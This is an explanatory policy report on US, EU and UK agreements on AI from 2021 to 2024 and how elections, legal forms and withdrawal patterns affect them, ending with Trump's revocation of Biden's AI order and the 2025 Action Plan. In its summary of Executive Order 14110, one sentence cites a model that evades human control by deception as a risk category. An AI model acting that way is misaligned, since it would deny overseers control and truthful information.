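# How changes of government affect AI cooperation between the US, the EU and the UK

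## What had the US, the EU and the UK agreed on AI by the end of 2024?

Between 2021 and 2024 the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom reached a set of agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). They covered a common vocabulary, joint research, tests of the most capable systems and, in one case, human rights. Officials and scientists did most of the work, and hardly any of the agreements were legally binding. The US, the EU and the UK all held elections in 2024. EU voters chose a new European Parliament in June, British voters replaced a Conservative government with a Labour one in July, and Americans returned Donald Trump to the presidency in November. By the end of December most of the ministers and commissioners who had negotiated the agreements had left office or were about to.

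### Frontier models, testing and institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as drafting a letter, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. The most widely accepted official wording is in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published in 2023. It includes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. A model can therefore be at the frontier one year and not the next without anyone changing it. The governments were particularly worried about these models because nobody fully understands their capabilities, which makes those capabilities hard to predict. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as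 areas of concern.

Pre-release testing is a response to that uncertainty. The developer gives a government body access to a model before the public can use it. The testers set the model tasks in a dangerous field, such as finding a flaw in software or giving practical help with making a biological weapon, and measure how far it gets. They pass the results to the developer, who can add safeguards or hold the model back. In the US and Britain, developers took part voluntarily.

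The idea gained political backing on 2 November 2023, at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. According to *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement published by the UK government, ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies supported testing models for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries". Most of that role fell to the US government, because eight of the ten companies are American. Of the other two, Mistral is French and Google DeepMind is a London firm with an American parent.

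AI safety institutes are government bodies that do this testing. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three had technical staff, a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. They can test models, publish their methods and advise, but they cannot fine companies or block releases. The British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. The European AI Office, which the European Commission launched in early 2024, also runs evaluations and sits with the institutes at international meetings, but unlike them it enforces EU law. Araujo and colleagues also reported doubts about the institutes, including that those which depend on good relations with developers may find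 it hard to judge them impartially.

A bilateral agreement has two parties and a multilateral agreement has three or more. The EU counts as one party when it signs as the EU, so an agreement between the EU and the US is bilateral even though the EU has 27 member countries. Either kind of agreement can be a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of intent that is not legally binding and that either side can drop.

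### The agreements

| Agreement | Date | Parties | Content | Legal force at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US Trade and Technology Council | June 2021 | EU, US | Ministerial meetings; joint work on AI terms, measurement and standards | None |
| Research arrangement on AI for the public good | 27 January 2023 | US State Department, European Commission | Joint research in five fields | Working arrangement between departments, not a treaty |
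| G7 Hiroshima process | October 2023 | Seven G7 countries and the EU | Principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | None; companies follow it by choice |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand from October 2024 | Shared account of frontier risks; further summits and research | None |
| US-UK MoU on AI safety | 1 April 2024 | US, UK | Shared test methods, a joint test, exchange of information | None |
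| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature from 5 September 2024 | Signatories include the US, the EU and the UK | AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding in form, but not yet in force |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 21 November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Common testing methods and research | None |

### Between Brussels and Washington

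The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was the oldest of these channels and had the widest brief. President Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, launched it at a summit in Brussels. Ministers and commissioners met six times between September 2021 and April 2024, according to the Commission's page *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*. Ten working groups of officials worked between meetings. The group on technology standards handled AI, and the wider programme also covered export controls, semiconductors and investment screening.

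The US and the EU adopted a statement on AI at the first meeting of their Trade and Technology Council, in Pittsburgh. It is annexed to the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021). They opposed social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' conduct, and agreed to discuss ways of measuring accuracy and bias and to study AI's effect on jobs. They did much less on regulation. Each side "notes" the other's plans, which were the Commission's proposal for an AI law and an American framework for managing AI risk. They also agreed that no cooperation would affect either side's regulatory autonomy. Six days later a news report in Science|Business, *US-EU agreement on artificial intelligence seen as a swipe at China* (2021), found little in common on regulation beyond a wish to take the moral high ground against Beijing.

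The most detailed product was the Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (December 2022). The EU and the US planned three expert groups, on terminology, on standards and tools, and on tracking risks. Shared terminology matters because a company cannot use the same test results in both places if "risk" or "bias" means one thing in Brussels and another in Washington. The longer-term plans included a public repository of ways to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy, and a tracker of AI incidents and harms. The roadmap acknowledged that the EU and the US might disagree on who should assess risks, who carries legal responsibility and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures. It also stated that the choice of tools for the repository would not constrain either side's regulators. The European Commission's one-page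 report *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), on a meeting with companies and civil society, states that "TTC will not produce standards".

When ministers of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) met in Leuven in April 2024, they had an updated list of jointly defined AI terms to show, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The European AI Office and the US institute also committed to a dialogue on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), risks and technological trends. In their passage on AI, the ministers mentioned neither a finished repository nor a working tracker, only "making progress" with the roadmap. Caroline Jeanmaire of Oxford University had already concluded in January 2023, in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, that the TTC's non-binding nature limited its impact, but still regarded it as the main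 platform for transatlantic coordination. The two judgments are compatible, since the TTC relied on officials' willingness to cooperate and neither side had asked it to bring their laws together.

The US State Department and the Commission's digital directorate signed the narrower research arrangement in January 2023 (European Commission, *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation*, 2023). It did not cover regulation or dangerous models. American and European scientists were to build models together for public uses. *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2023) lists the five fields: extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health and medicine, the electric grid, and agriculture. Fourteen months later the ministers in Leuven reported "substantial progress", by which they meant that working groups had defined milestones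 in several of the fields.

### Between London and Washington

The US-UK memorandum was more specific and covered how the two countries' institutes would test models together. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, signed it on 1 April 2024. Donelan's written statement to Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), presented it as a way to follow through on the commitments made at Bletchley. The U.S. Department of Commerce promised in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* that the institutes would "work seamlessly with each other".

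The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), is more cautiously worded. The institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, covering methods, infrastructure and processes. They also intend to collaborate on technical research, share information across all their activities and "explore" staff exchanges. The only numerical target is at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model. This was a modest start, since testing a public model does not require access to a developer's unreleased work. Each institute can share information only as national law and its contracts allow, so a company that lends a model to one institute could presumably use its contract to restrict what that institute tells the other. The two governments also undertook to seek similar partnerships with other countries, so they did not see bilateral cooperation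 as competing with multilateral cooperation.

### Among many governments

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima process on AI in 2023 under Japan's presidency. On 30 October that year it published guiding principles and a code of conduct. Companies that follow the code test their advanced AI systems for risks before and after release and report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do. Julia Tréhu and Raquel Jorge Ricart of the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, record in *Global AI Governance* that the EU and the US endorsed the code. At Leuven the two sides encouraged developers to apply it and called it a complement to their own systems.

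The Bletchley Declaration followed within days, with a far more varied group of signatories that included China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia alongside the US, the EU and the UK. They agreed that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They set themselves the tasks of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies on them country by country, "recognising our approaches may differ". They created no institution and accepted no duty to test, but they agreed to meet again in 2024. The wording was probably loose because both China and the US had to accept it. Only eleven governments, counting the EU as one, backed the more specific statement on testing, and China did not.

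The institutes' network grew out of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Italy and Germany were potential members because they had signed. In September, however, the US government named Kenya as the last member for the time being. On 21 November officials from the ten members launched the International Network in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described them as "technical organisations", and TIME reported the launch as a significant step forward for international collaboration.

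At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images and sound generated by AI), according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute. The separate pledges add up to that total only if one counts a single year of South Korea's four-year commitment. Foundations and a fund with industry backing pledged a little over $4 million of the total.

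American, British and Singaporean experts had also led a first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had developed and made freely available. They measured its general academic knowledge, its performance in different languages and its tendency to "hallucinate", or make up claims, but did not test whether it was dangerous. The main lesson was that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the result, which matters if one country is to accept another's test results. The US became the first chair, and the members left most questions of governance and the timetable of meetings for discussion in San Francisco.

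The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the US, the EU and the UK all signed that day. A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that public bodies' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, the state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other measures to the same end. States may exempt their national security activities. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and no signatory had ratified it by the end of 2024.

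### Three ways of governing AI at home

The EU's AI Act, which applies in its 27 member states, entered into force in August 2024, with duties due to phase in over the following years. The duties are stricter for riskier uses. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts requirements on high-risk uses such as hiring. It also sets rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable. Companies that break the rules face fines. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states keep those powers. Tréhu and Jorge Ricart doubted that the Act would spread abroad as readily as the EU's data protection law had, since its obligations are more specific and arrive in stages.

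The US had no comprehensive AI statute. The Biden administration relied on Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed federal agencies to write standards and rules for AI, and on voluntary commitments from companies. Seven leading developers made such commitments to the White House in July 2023, including one to test their systems before release, and others joined later. NIST's framework for managing AI risk was also voluntary. Tréhu and Jorge Ricart observed that many of the order's provisions were non-binding and depended on how each agency carried them out, while the states added rules of their own. The president had done all this without Congress, so the next president could undo it without Congress.

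In a March 2023 white paper, Britain's Conservative government set out five principles for AI, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left the existing regulators for data protection, competition, finance and medicines to apply them in their own fields. It created no AI regulator and proposed no AI law. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 said it would legislate on the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of the year. UK AISI, the best-funded of the institutes, therefore had no statutory basis.

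### What was binding

These differences help to explain why the three cooperated mostly on vocabulary, research and testing methods, which required no changes to the law. They also chose the legal form of their agreements deliberately. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, handled a draft of the December 2022 TTC statement and its AI roadmap under the procedure for "non-binding instruments" (Council of the European Union, *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*, 2022). The Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration, the US-UK memorandum and the Network's mission statement were all voluntary. Only the Council of Europe's convention could bind its parties, and it was not in force. So in December 2024, none of the agreements in the table gave the US, the EU or the UK a legal claim against another that stopped cooperating.

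Officials got things done without legally binding agreements, including the joint definitions and the Llama test. But the work could continue only while each government wanted it to, and the ministers at Leuven seem to have known this. With elections approaching on both sides of the Atlantic, they wrote that the TTC's work would stay relevant while allowing "the necessary flexibility to adapt to changing circumstances", and that they would spend the rest of 2024 consulting companies and civil society about its future. They did not meet again that year.

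## Why can a change of government undo an AI agreement?

Governments make most AI agreements without legislative approval, so a new government can end them without it too. An incoming president or minister also has more reason to end an agreement than the outgoing one, because they did not negotiate it and often did not support the policy behind it. How hard an agreement is to end depends partly on its legal form and partly on domestic politics.

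### Who can end an agreement, and how

The table runs from the weakest legal form to the strongest, as lawyers usually rank them.

| Form | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | The president or a cabinet secretary, by a statement or by silence; same day | The prime minister or a minister, in the same way; same day | The institution that endorsed it, in the same way; same day |
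| Memorandum of understanding (MoU) | The department that signed, by letter; days | The department that signed, by letter; days | The Commission, normally with the Council's agreement, by letter; weeks |
| Executive order | The president, by signing a new order; same day | No exact equivalent; a minister withdraws a policy, same day | No exact equivalent; the Commission repeals its own decision, in weeks |
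| Executive agreement | The president, usually by giving the notice the agreement sets; often months | No separate category; the rules on treaties apply | No separate category; the rules on treaties apply |
| Statute | Congress, by a repeal that the president signs; months or years | Parliament, by a new act; months, or longer if the Lords resist | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal; often more than a year |
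| Treaty | The president, in practice alone, by giving notice; often three months to a year | Ministers, by giving notice, after an act of Parliament if leaving would change domestic law | The Council, with Parliament's consent in many fields, then notice |

Nearly all the AI agreements that the US, the EU and the UK had reached by the end of 2024 were declarations or memoranda. AI governance elsewhere is similar. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed existing efforts and found that many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

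An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct the agencies that cooperate with foreign partners, but no foreign government is party to it. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, on his first day back in office. Formal rules that an agency has made under an order last longer, because the agency normally has to consult the public before repealing them.

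American law has two routes to a binding international agreement, the treaty and the executive agreement, while most countries have one, as the legal scholar Julian Nyarko explains in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement does not, and there are two main types. Congress approves a congressional-executive agreement by a simple majority in both houses, usually through a law that authorises the president in advance to make agreements on a subject. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers, and the administration only has to report it to Congress. International law treats all these agreements as treaties, so other governments need not care which route the president took.

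A treaty can be easier to leave than to make. The US Constitution sets out how the Senate approves a treaty but not how the country leaves one, and presidents have left treaties on their own authority. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress challenged him in court, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule on the merits. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, so Congress can pass one to protect a treaty. In December 2023 it barred the president from leaving NATO without the Senate's approval or a new act of Congress.

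In Britain the government signs treaties and Parliament has a limited chance to object. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. If the House of Commons votes against it, ministers can explain why they still want to ratify, and another 21 sitting days begin. The Commons can vote against it again, and so in principle block the treaty indefinitely. If only the House of Lords objects, ministers can ratify after explaining why. The Act does not guarantee a debate or a vote, and it does not cover memoranda or withdrawal from treaties. Michelle Donelan could therefore sign the 2024 memorandum on AI safety with the US without Parliament's approval. Ministers can usually withdraw from a treaty without Parliament's approval too, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that they needed an act of Parliament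 before giving notice to leave the EU, because leaving would change domestic law.

Of the three, the EU has the procedure that involves the most people. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the Council authorises negotiations, the Commission usually conducts them, and the Council signs and concludes the agreement. The European Parliament must consent to several classes of agreement, including those in fields where it legislates jointly with the Council. The two passed the AI Act jointly, so a binding AI agreement would probably need Parliament's consent. Non-binding agreements don't need it, and Parliament never voted on the declarations of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. Article 218 has few rules on leaving an agreement, but the Council sought Parliament's consent before the EU gave notice in 2024 that it was leaving the Energy Charter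 Treaty. The exit took effect a year later.

### The game at two tables

An agreement's legal form determines who can end it, but not why they would want to. The best-known explanation of that comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam's 1988 paper *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. Putnam described a negotiator as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with the people at home whose approval the negotiator needs, such as legislators, party colleagues, other ministries and industry groups. He called the range of deals that would pass at home the "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

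An election can leave two governments with no terms that both can accept. As an invented example, suppose governments are negotiating how strictly to test frontier models, on a scale from 0 (no testing) to 10 (compulsory testing, with the power to block a release). Domestic politics would allow the US to accept anything from 0 to 4 and the UK anything from 2 to 7, so the two can settle between 2 and 4. Then an election moves the American range to 0 to 1, and the ranges no longer overlap, even though the British range hasn't changed. If the EU will accept only 5 to 10, its range didn't overlap with the American one even before the election, so those two would have had to negotiate over something else, such as shared definitions. Adding a government to the talks can narrow the overlap but not widen it, which is one starting point for the argument that unstable politics favours bilateral agreements.

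Putnam also distinguished between a government that breaks a promise because it gains by doing so and one that breaks it because it cannot get the promise approved at home, which he called involuntary defection. A change of government blurs this distinction, because the new government never made the promise and the old one would have kept it.

The model applies to leaving as well as joining. Weyrauch (2021) argues in a conference draft, *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, that a government also has to win approval at home to leave an organisation, and may stay in one it dislikes because it expects opposition. He found two rival predictions about coalition governments in earlier research. Coalition partners might act more boldly because they share the blame, or they might veto one another and leave things as they are. A government faces few such obstacles to ending an AI memorandum,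 because no vote is required and few voters would know that it existed.

Party politics can suddenly and substantially shift the American win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) ran four survey experiments in the US during the first Trump administration and found that support for leaving international organisations split by party, with Democrats tending to oppose it. Americans were also more favourable to leaving when it was presented as good for the national interest. The experiments were not about AI, and people may have much weaker opinions about joint software tests.

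### How long agreements last

Nyarko (2019) tested whether the form of an American agreement affects how long it survives. His data came from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of binding US agreements. The working version of the article covered 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that the list reported between 1982 and 2012. An agreement counted as ended if it appeared in one edition but not the next. He then used survival analysis, a method common in medical research, to estimate the chance each year that an agreement still in force would end. The method can also use agreements that were still in force when the data ran out.

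Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, and in the published article they also outlasted congressional-executive agreements in particular. The difference remained after Nyarko controlled for other influences, such as which president had signed. He argues that winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and favours, so a president will do it only for a promise he means the country to keep. Other governments can therefore read the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement as a sign of how serious he is.

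Koremenos (2019), in a response to the article, pointed out that it measures durability by how long an agreement lasts. This is a rough measure, because an agreement can expire without any bad faith, as the START I nuclear arms treaty did in December 2009. Presidents may also choose the treaty form for subjects on which Democrats and Republicans already agree, in which case that consensus, more than the Senate vote, would keep treaties in force. Legal scholars also disagree about which form is easier for a president to leave. Nyarko records that Oona Hathaway of Yale thought congressional-executive agreements were harder to leave unilaterally, while Koremenos had found withdrawal clauses in 70% of a random sample of agreements registered with the UN. Such a clause lets a later president leave lawfully, whatever the form.

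### Why states leave international organisations

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas asked in 2019 why states leave international organisations. In data on 493 organisations since 1945, they found about 200 withdrawals. They used a statistical model for rare events to estimate what made a state more likely to leave an organisation in a given year. Each observation was one state's membership of one organisation in one year. According to Weyrauch, their models used between about 150,000 and 420,000 observations, so exits were very rare, even among states that disagreed with the other members.

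Disagreement was nonetheless one of the main factors. States were more likely to leave an organisation when their preferences diverged from those of the other members and when other states had left. The next most important factor was the level of democracy in the country and in the organisation. Nationalism did not explain exits. When the two researchers compared nationalist governments with others that were similar in such respects as economic growth, the difference in exits was well within what chance would produce.

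Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas considered changes in a government's political orientation in their study of why countries leave international organizations, but did not report them among the main causes. This counts against the expectation that each election will bring a wave of exits. A change of government could still contribute indirectly, because a new government that takes a different line abroad moves its country away from the other members, and this effect would probably appear as disagreement in their model. Seung-Whan Choi, another political scientist, objected that the study measured the nationalism of parties but not that of leaders. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas replied that leaders often cannot leave on their own, since legislatures and notice periods can prevent or delay a threatened exit.

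In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, with no recent increase. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most exits as a last attempt by states with declining power to bargain for change. They now think that exits rarely spread from one country to another, which seems to conflict with their 2019 result, but they find that domestic change can lead one country to leave several organisations at once.

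About half the states that leave an international organisation come back, sometimes after a change of government. The US gave notice in 1983, under Ronald Reagan, that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and returned in 2003 under George W. Bush, also a Republican. It left again in 2018 under Trump, returned in 2023 under Biden, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Most organisations require six months to a year's notice, and an election can fall within that period. Trump announced in 2020 that the US would leave the World Health Organization, but Biden cancelled the exit on his first day in office, before it took effect.

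### How far these findings apply to AI

Neither study covers agreements like those on AI. Nyarko's data come from *Treaties in Force*, which lists binding agreements, so they exclude memoranda. If promises that are easier to make end sooner, memoranda should end sooner than executive agreements, but nobody has tested this in his data. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only organisations with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. This excludes the Trade and Technology Council, which had two parties, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had no treaty.

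Of these findings, the rarity of exits therefore applies least well to AI declarations. A country that leaves a treaty organisation has to give notice, loses its vote and damages its reputation, but it can abandon an AI declaration without giving notice or losing a vote. Weyrauch cites a much higher figure from the lawyer Laurence Helfer, who found that between 1975 and 2004 a state left some multilateral agreement every ten days on average. The two figures cannot be compared directly because there are far more agreements than organisations, but they suggest that it is not rare for states to leave commitments that have no organisation around them.

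The finding about disagreement probably applies to AI too, since it isn't specific to postal rates or whaling. The finding that half of leavers return is less reassuring for AI, because they can be away for years. The first American absence from UNESCO lasted almost twenty years and the second five. Test methods for frontier models can go out of date within one presidential term, so a government that returned after four years would find most of the shared work needed redoing.

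### Four ways cooperation weakens

Formal withdrawal is the most visible way for a new government to undo an agreement. The government announces that it is leaving, gives any required notice and leaves on a date that researchers can record. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) recount in *Exit from International Organizations* that Trump ordered a review of every US membership of an intergovernmental organisation in February 2025. In January 2026 his administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. The list includes the UN's climate convention, as the political scientist Brian Greenhill noted in an interview with Clary in *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations*. The Senate had approved that treaty. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of the 66 are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the US belongs.

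A government can let an agreement lapse without announcing it or abolishing anything. Some agreements run for a fixed term, and others continue only if somebody calls the next meeting. The ministers of the Trade and Technology Council, for example, met in April 2024 but did not meet again that year.

A government can also keep an agreement but take away the staff or the money. The US stopped paying its dues to UNESCO in 2011, after the organisation admitted Palestine, but stayed a member until 2018. The payments stopped because American laws from the early 1990s forbade them, not because the government changed. Barack Obama was president for the first five years of non-payment. Legislatures control budgets, so they can weaken cooperation that a president wants to keep.

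The fourth way is to remain a member but stop taking part, or to take part in order to block the work. The first Trump administration stayed in the World Trade Organization (WTO) but blocked new judges for its appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few to hear new cases. Biden continued the block. In milder cases, a government sends a junior official instead of a minister, or sends nobody. The 2019 study of withdrawals explicitly excluded such absences, along with unpaid contributions. Much cooperation can therefore stop even when few countries withdraw.

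### How the US-UK memorandum could lapse

Either the American or the British government could end their April 2024 memorandum on AI safety with a letter. Neither has much reason to, because it could get the same result by doing less, without the dispute that a public withdrawal would cause. The memorandum records only what the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to do, so either government can let one part of the cooperation lapse without ending the rest.

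The memorandum's only numerical target is one joint test of a public model. For a second test, somebody has to propose a model, agree the method with the other side and find the time. If new ministers have other priorities and nobody proposes another test, the joint work ends after the first one, and the institutes will still have met the target.

Staffing is even more vulnerable, particularly on the American side, where the AI Safety Institute had only around a dozen people in 2024. Sharing test methods depends on specialists who know their counterparts and can explain why their results differ. If half the American team left, the UK institute could keep sending its methods, but the Americans might have nobody with time to use them. Neither institute had its own statute, so a minister could shrink it or reassign its staff without a legislative vote.

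Information sharing could stop even if both institutes remained fully staffed. A new US administration could interpret the legal limits on sharing more strictly, perhaps on national security grounds, and still comply with the memorandum. A developer that no longer felt political pressure to cooperate could also use its contract to keep results from the other institute, or stop providing models altogether.

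The institutes might also keep talking, but about fewer things. A shared approach to evaluating models depends on both institutes wanting to find out the same things. If one government told its testers to concentrate on foreign models and the other told its testers to concentrate on criminal misuse, their tests would overlap less, though officials on both sides could truthfully say that the partnership continued.

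An outsider would have trouble telling when a government had stopped work under a memorandum without ending it. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives the British Parliament no role in memoranda, so members would have to think to ask whether the work was continuing. The clearest sign would be a year without a joint test or publication. A later government could resume the work without negotiating anything, since the memorandum would still be in place, but it would have to rebuild the teams first.

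## What happened to US executive orders on AI?

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Biden's policy had been to work with other governments to manage the risks of AI. By July Trump had replaced it with a policy of persuading allied governments to buy American AI. In June 2026 he added a scheme, run by the Treasury and two security agencies, in which companies can volunteer their frontier models for testing before release. He did all of this by order or announcement, without a vote in Congress.

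### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists guidelines, plans, reports and other documents for federal agencies to write, with a deadline for each. In Section 4.2, Biden also directed the commerce secretary to require companies developing the largest models to report to the government.

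The duty covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave the examples of a model that helps non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, one that finds and exploits software flaws automatically, and one that evades human control by deception. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

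Developers had to report their training plans, the steps they took to protect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. They did not have to give the government the model itself, and the government gained no power to stop a release. Little was publicly known about how these confidential exchanges worked, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025).

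A president needs legal authority to impose such a duty on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, described as a Cold War law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Act is still in force, so a later president could try to impose the same duty with a new order.

Biden used a second law, on emergency economic powers, to have the Commerce Department propose rules for cloud computing. American cloud providers would have to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. They would have had to report British and European developers too, because "foreign" covered allies as well as adversaries.

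Biden also directed his officials to work with other countries on AI outside military and intelligence matters. The secretary of state was to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework" for managing AI's risks, encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made, and develop common principles for regulation. The commerce secretary had 270 days to write a plan for promoting AI standards worldwide, including shared terminology, which the EU-US Trade and Technology Council was already working on. The secretary of homeland security was to work with allies on protecting critical infrastructure.

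### What the revocation ended

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, along with 77 of Biden's other measures (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). None of the 78 is an agreement with a foreign government.

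The duty to report test results ended that day, as did work on proposed rules, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. One of those rules might have preserved the duty for a while, because formal rules take longer to repeal than executive orders. The Commerce Department proposed it in September 2024 to give the reporting requirements a firmer footing (the text is on govinfo, the government's publishing site), but had not finished it when Biden left office.

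Much else outlasted the order.

| Biden's measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report training plans and test results | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Proposed regulation on the same duty | Halted on 20 January 2025, before it became final |
| Instructions on international work | Ended on 20 January 2025, after most deadlines had passed |
| Reports and guidelines already published | Stayed available, but Trump ordered a review |
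| Two budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI | Survived the revocation; Trump ordered their revision within 60 days |
| AI Safety Institute | Survived, under a new name from June 2025 |
| National emergency over cyberattacks, which the cloud rules relied on | Still in effect in March 2025 |
| Executive Order 14141 on data centres, signed in January 2025 | In force until 23 July 2025 |

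Trump said on his second day in office that he would not rescind the order on data centres. He revoked it six months later, according to the notes to the US Code on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

People who followed the order closely disagreed about how much the repeal mattered. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Associated Press that the order's work was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* also found that the repeal "had little substantive impact", because agencies had essentially finished their tasks. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, called it a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". Givens and the Council are right about the reports and guidelines, which agencies had to write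 only once, but less right about the reporting duty, which would have applied to each new model above the threshold.

### "Global AI dominance"

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is easy to confuse with the earlier order, which made the revocation, and in December 2025 Trump himself wrongly credited the revocation to Order 14179.

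Order 14179 made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, the economy and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. He also told them to identify any agency actions under Biden's order that might conflict with the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

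The order does not mention allies, international bodies or the AI Safety Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations noted the institute's omission and cited research recommending that the government strengthen the institute and make it the focal point for cooperation with allies on frontier AI. For the next six months, foreign governments knew that the US wanted to dominate AI but had little official guidance on what it wanted from them.

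### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, counts more than 100 policy actions under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. About 16 fall under diplomacy and security. The plan has no legal force, so agencies have to carry it out using existing powers or under separate orders.

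The diplomacy section of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* sets the goal of driving "adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". The US would use its lead to build "an enduring global alliance" while keeping adversaries from benefiting. Biden had asked his officials to develop common principles for regulating AI, whereas Trump's plan is for allies to get their AI from the US.

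Trump gave the export part of the plan legal effect the same day. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he signed three orders alongside the plan, on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres, and exports. The export order covers what officials call the full stack, meaning models, hardware and software sold together. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, companies had 90 days from a public call to submit proposals, and the government would help promote the packages in allied countries. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, expected the government to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months.

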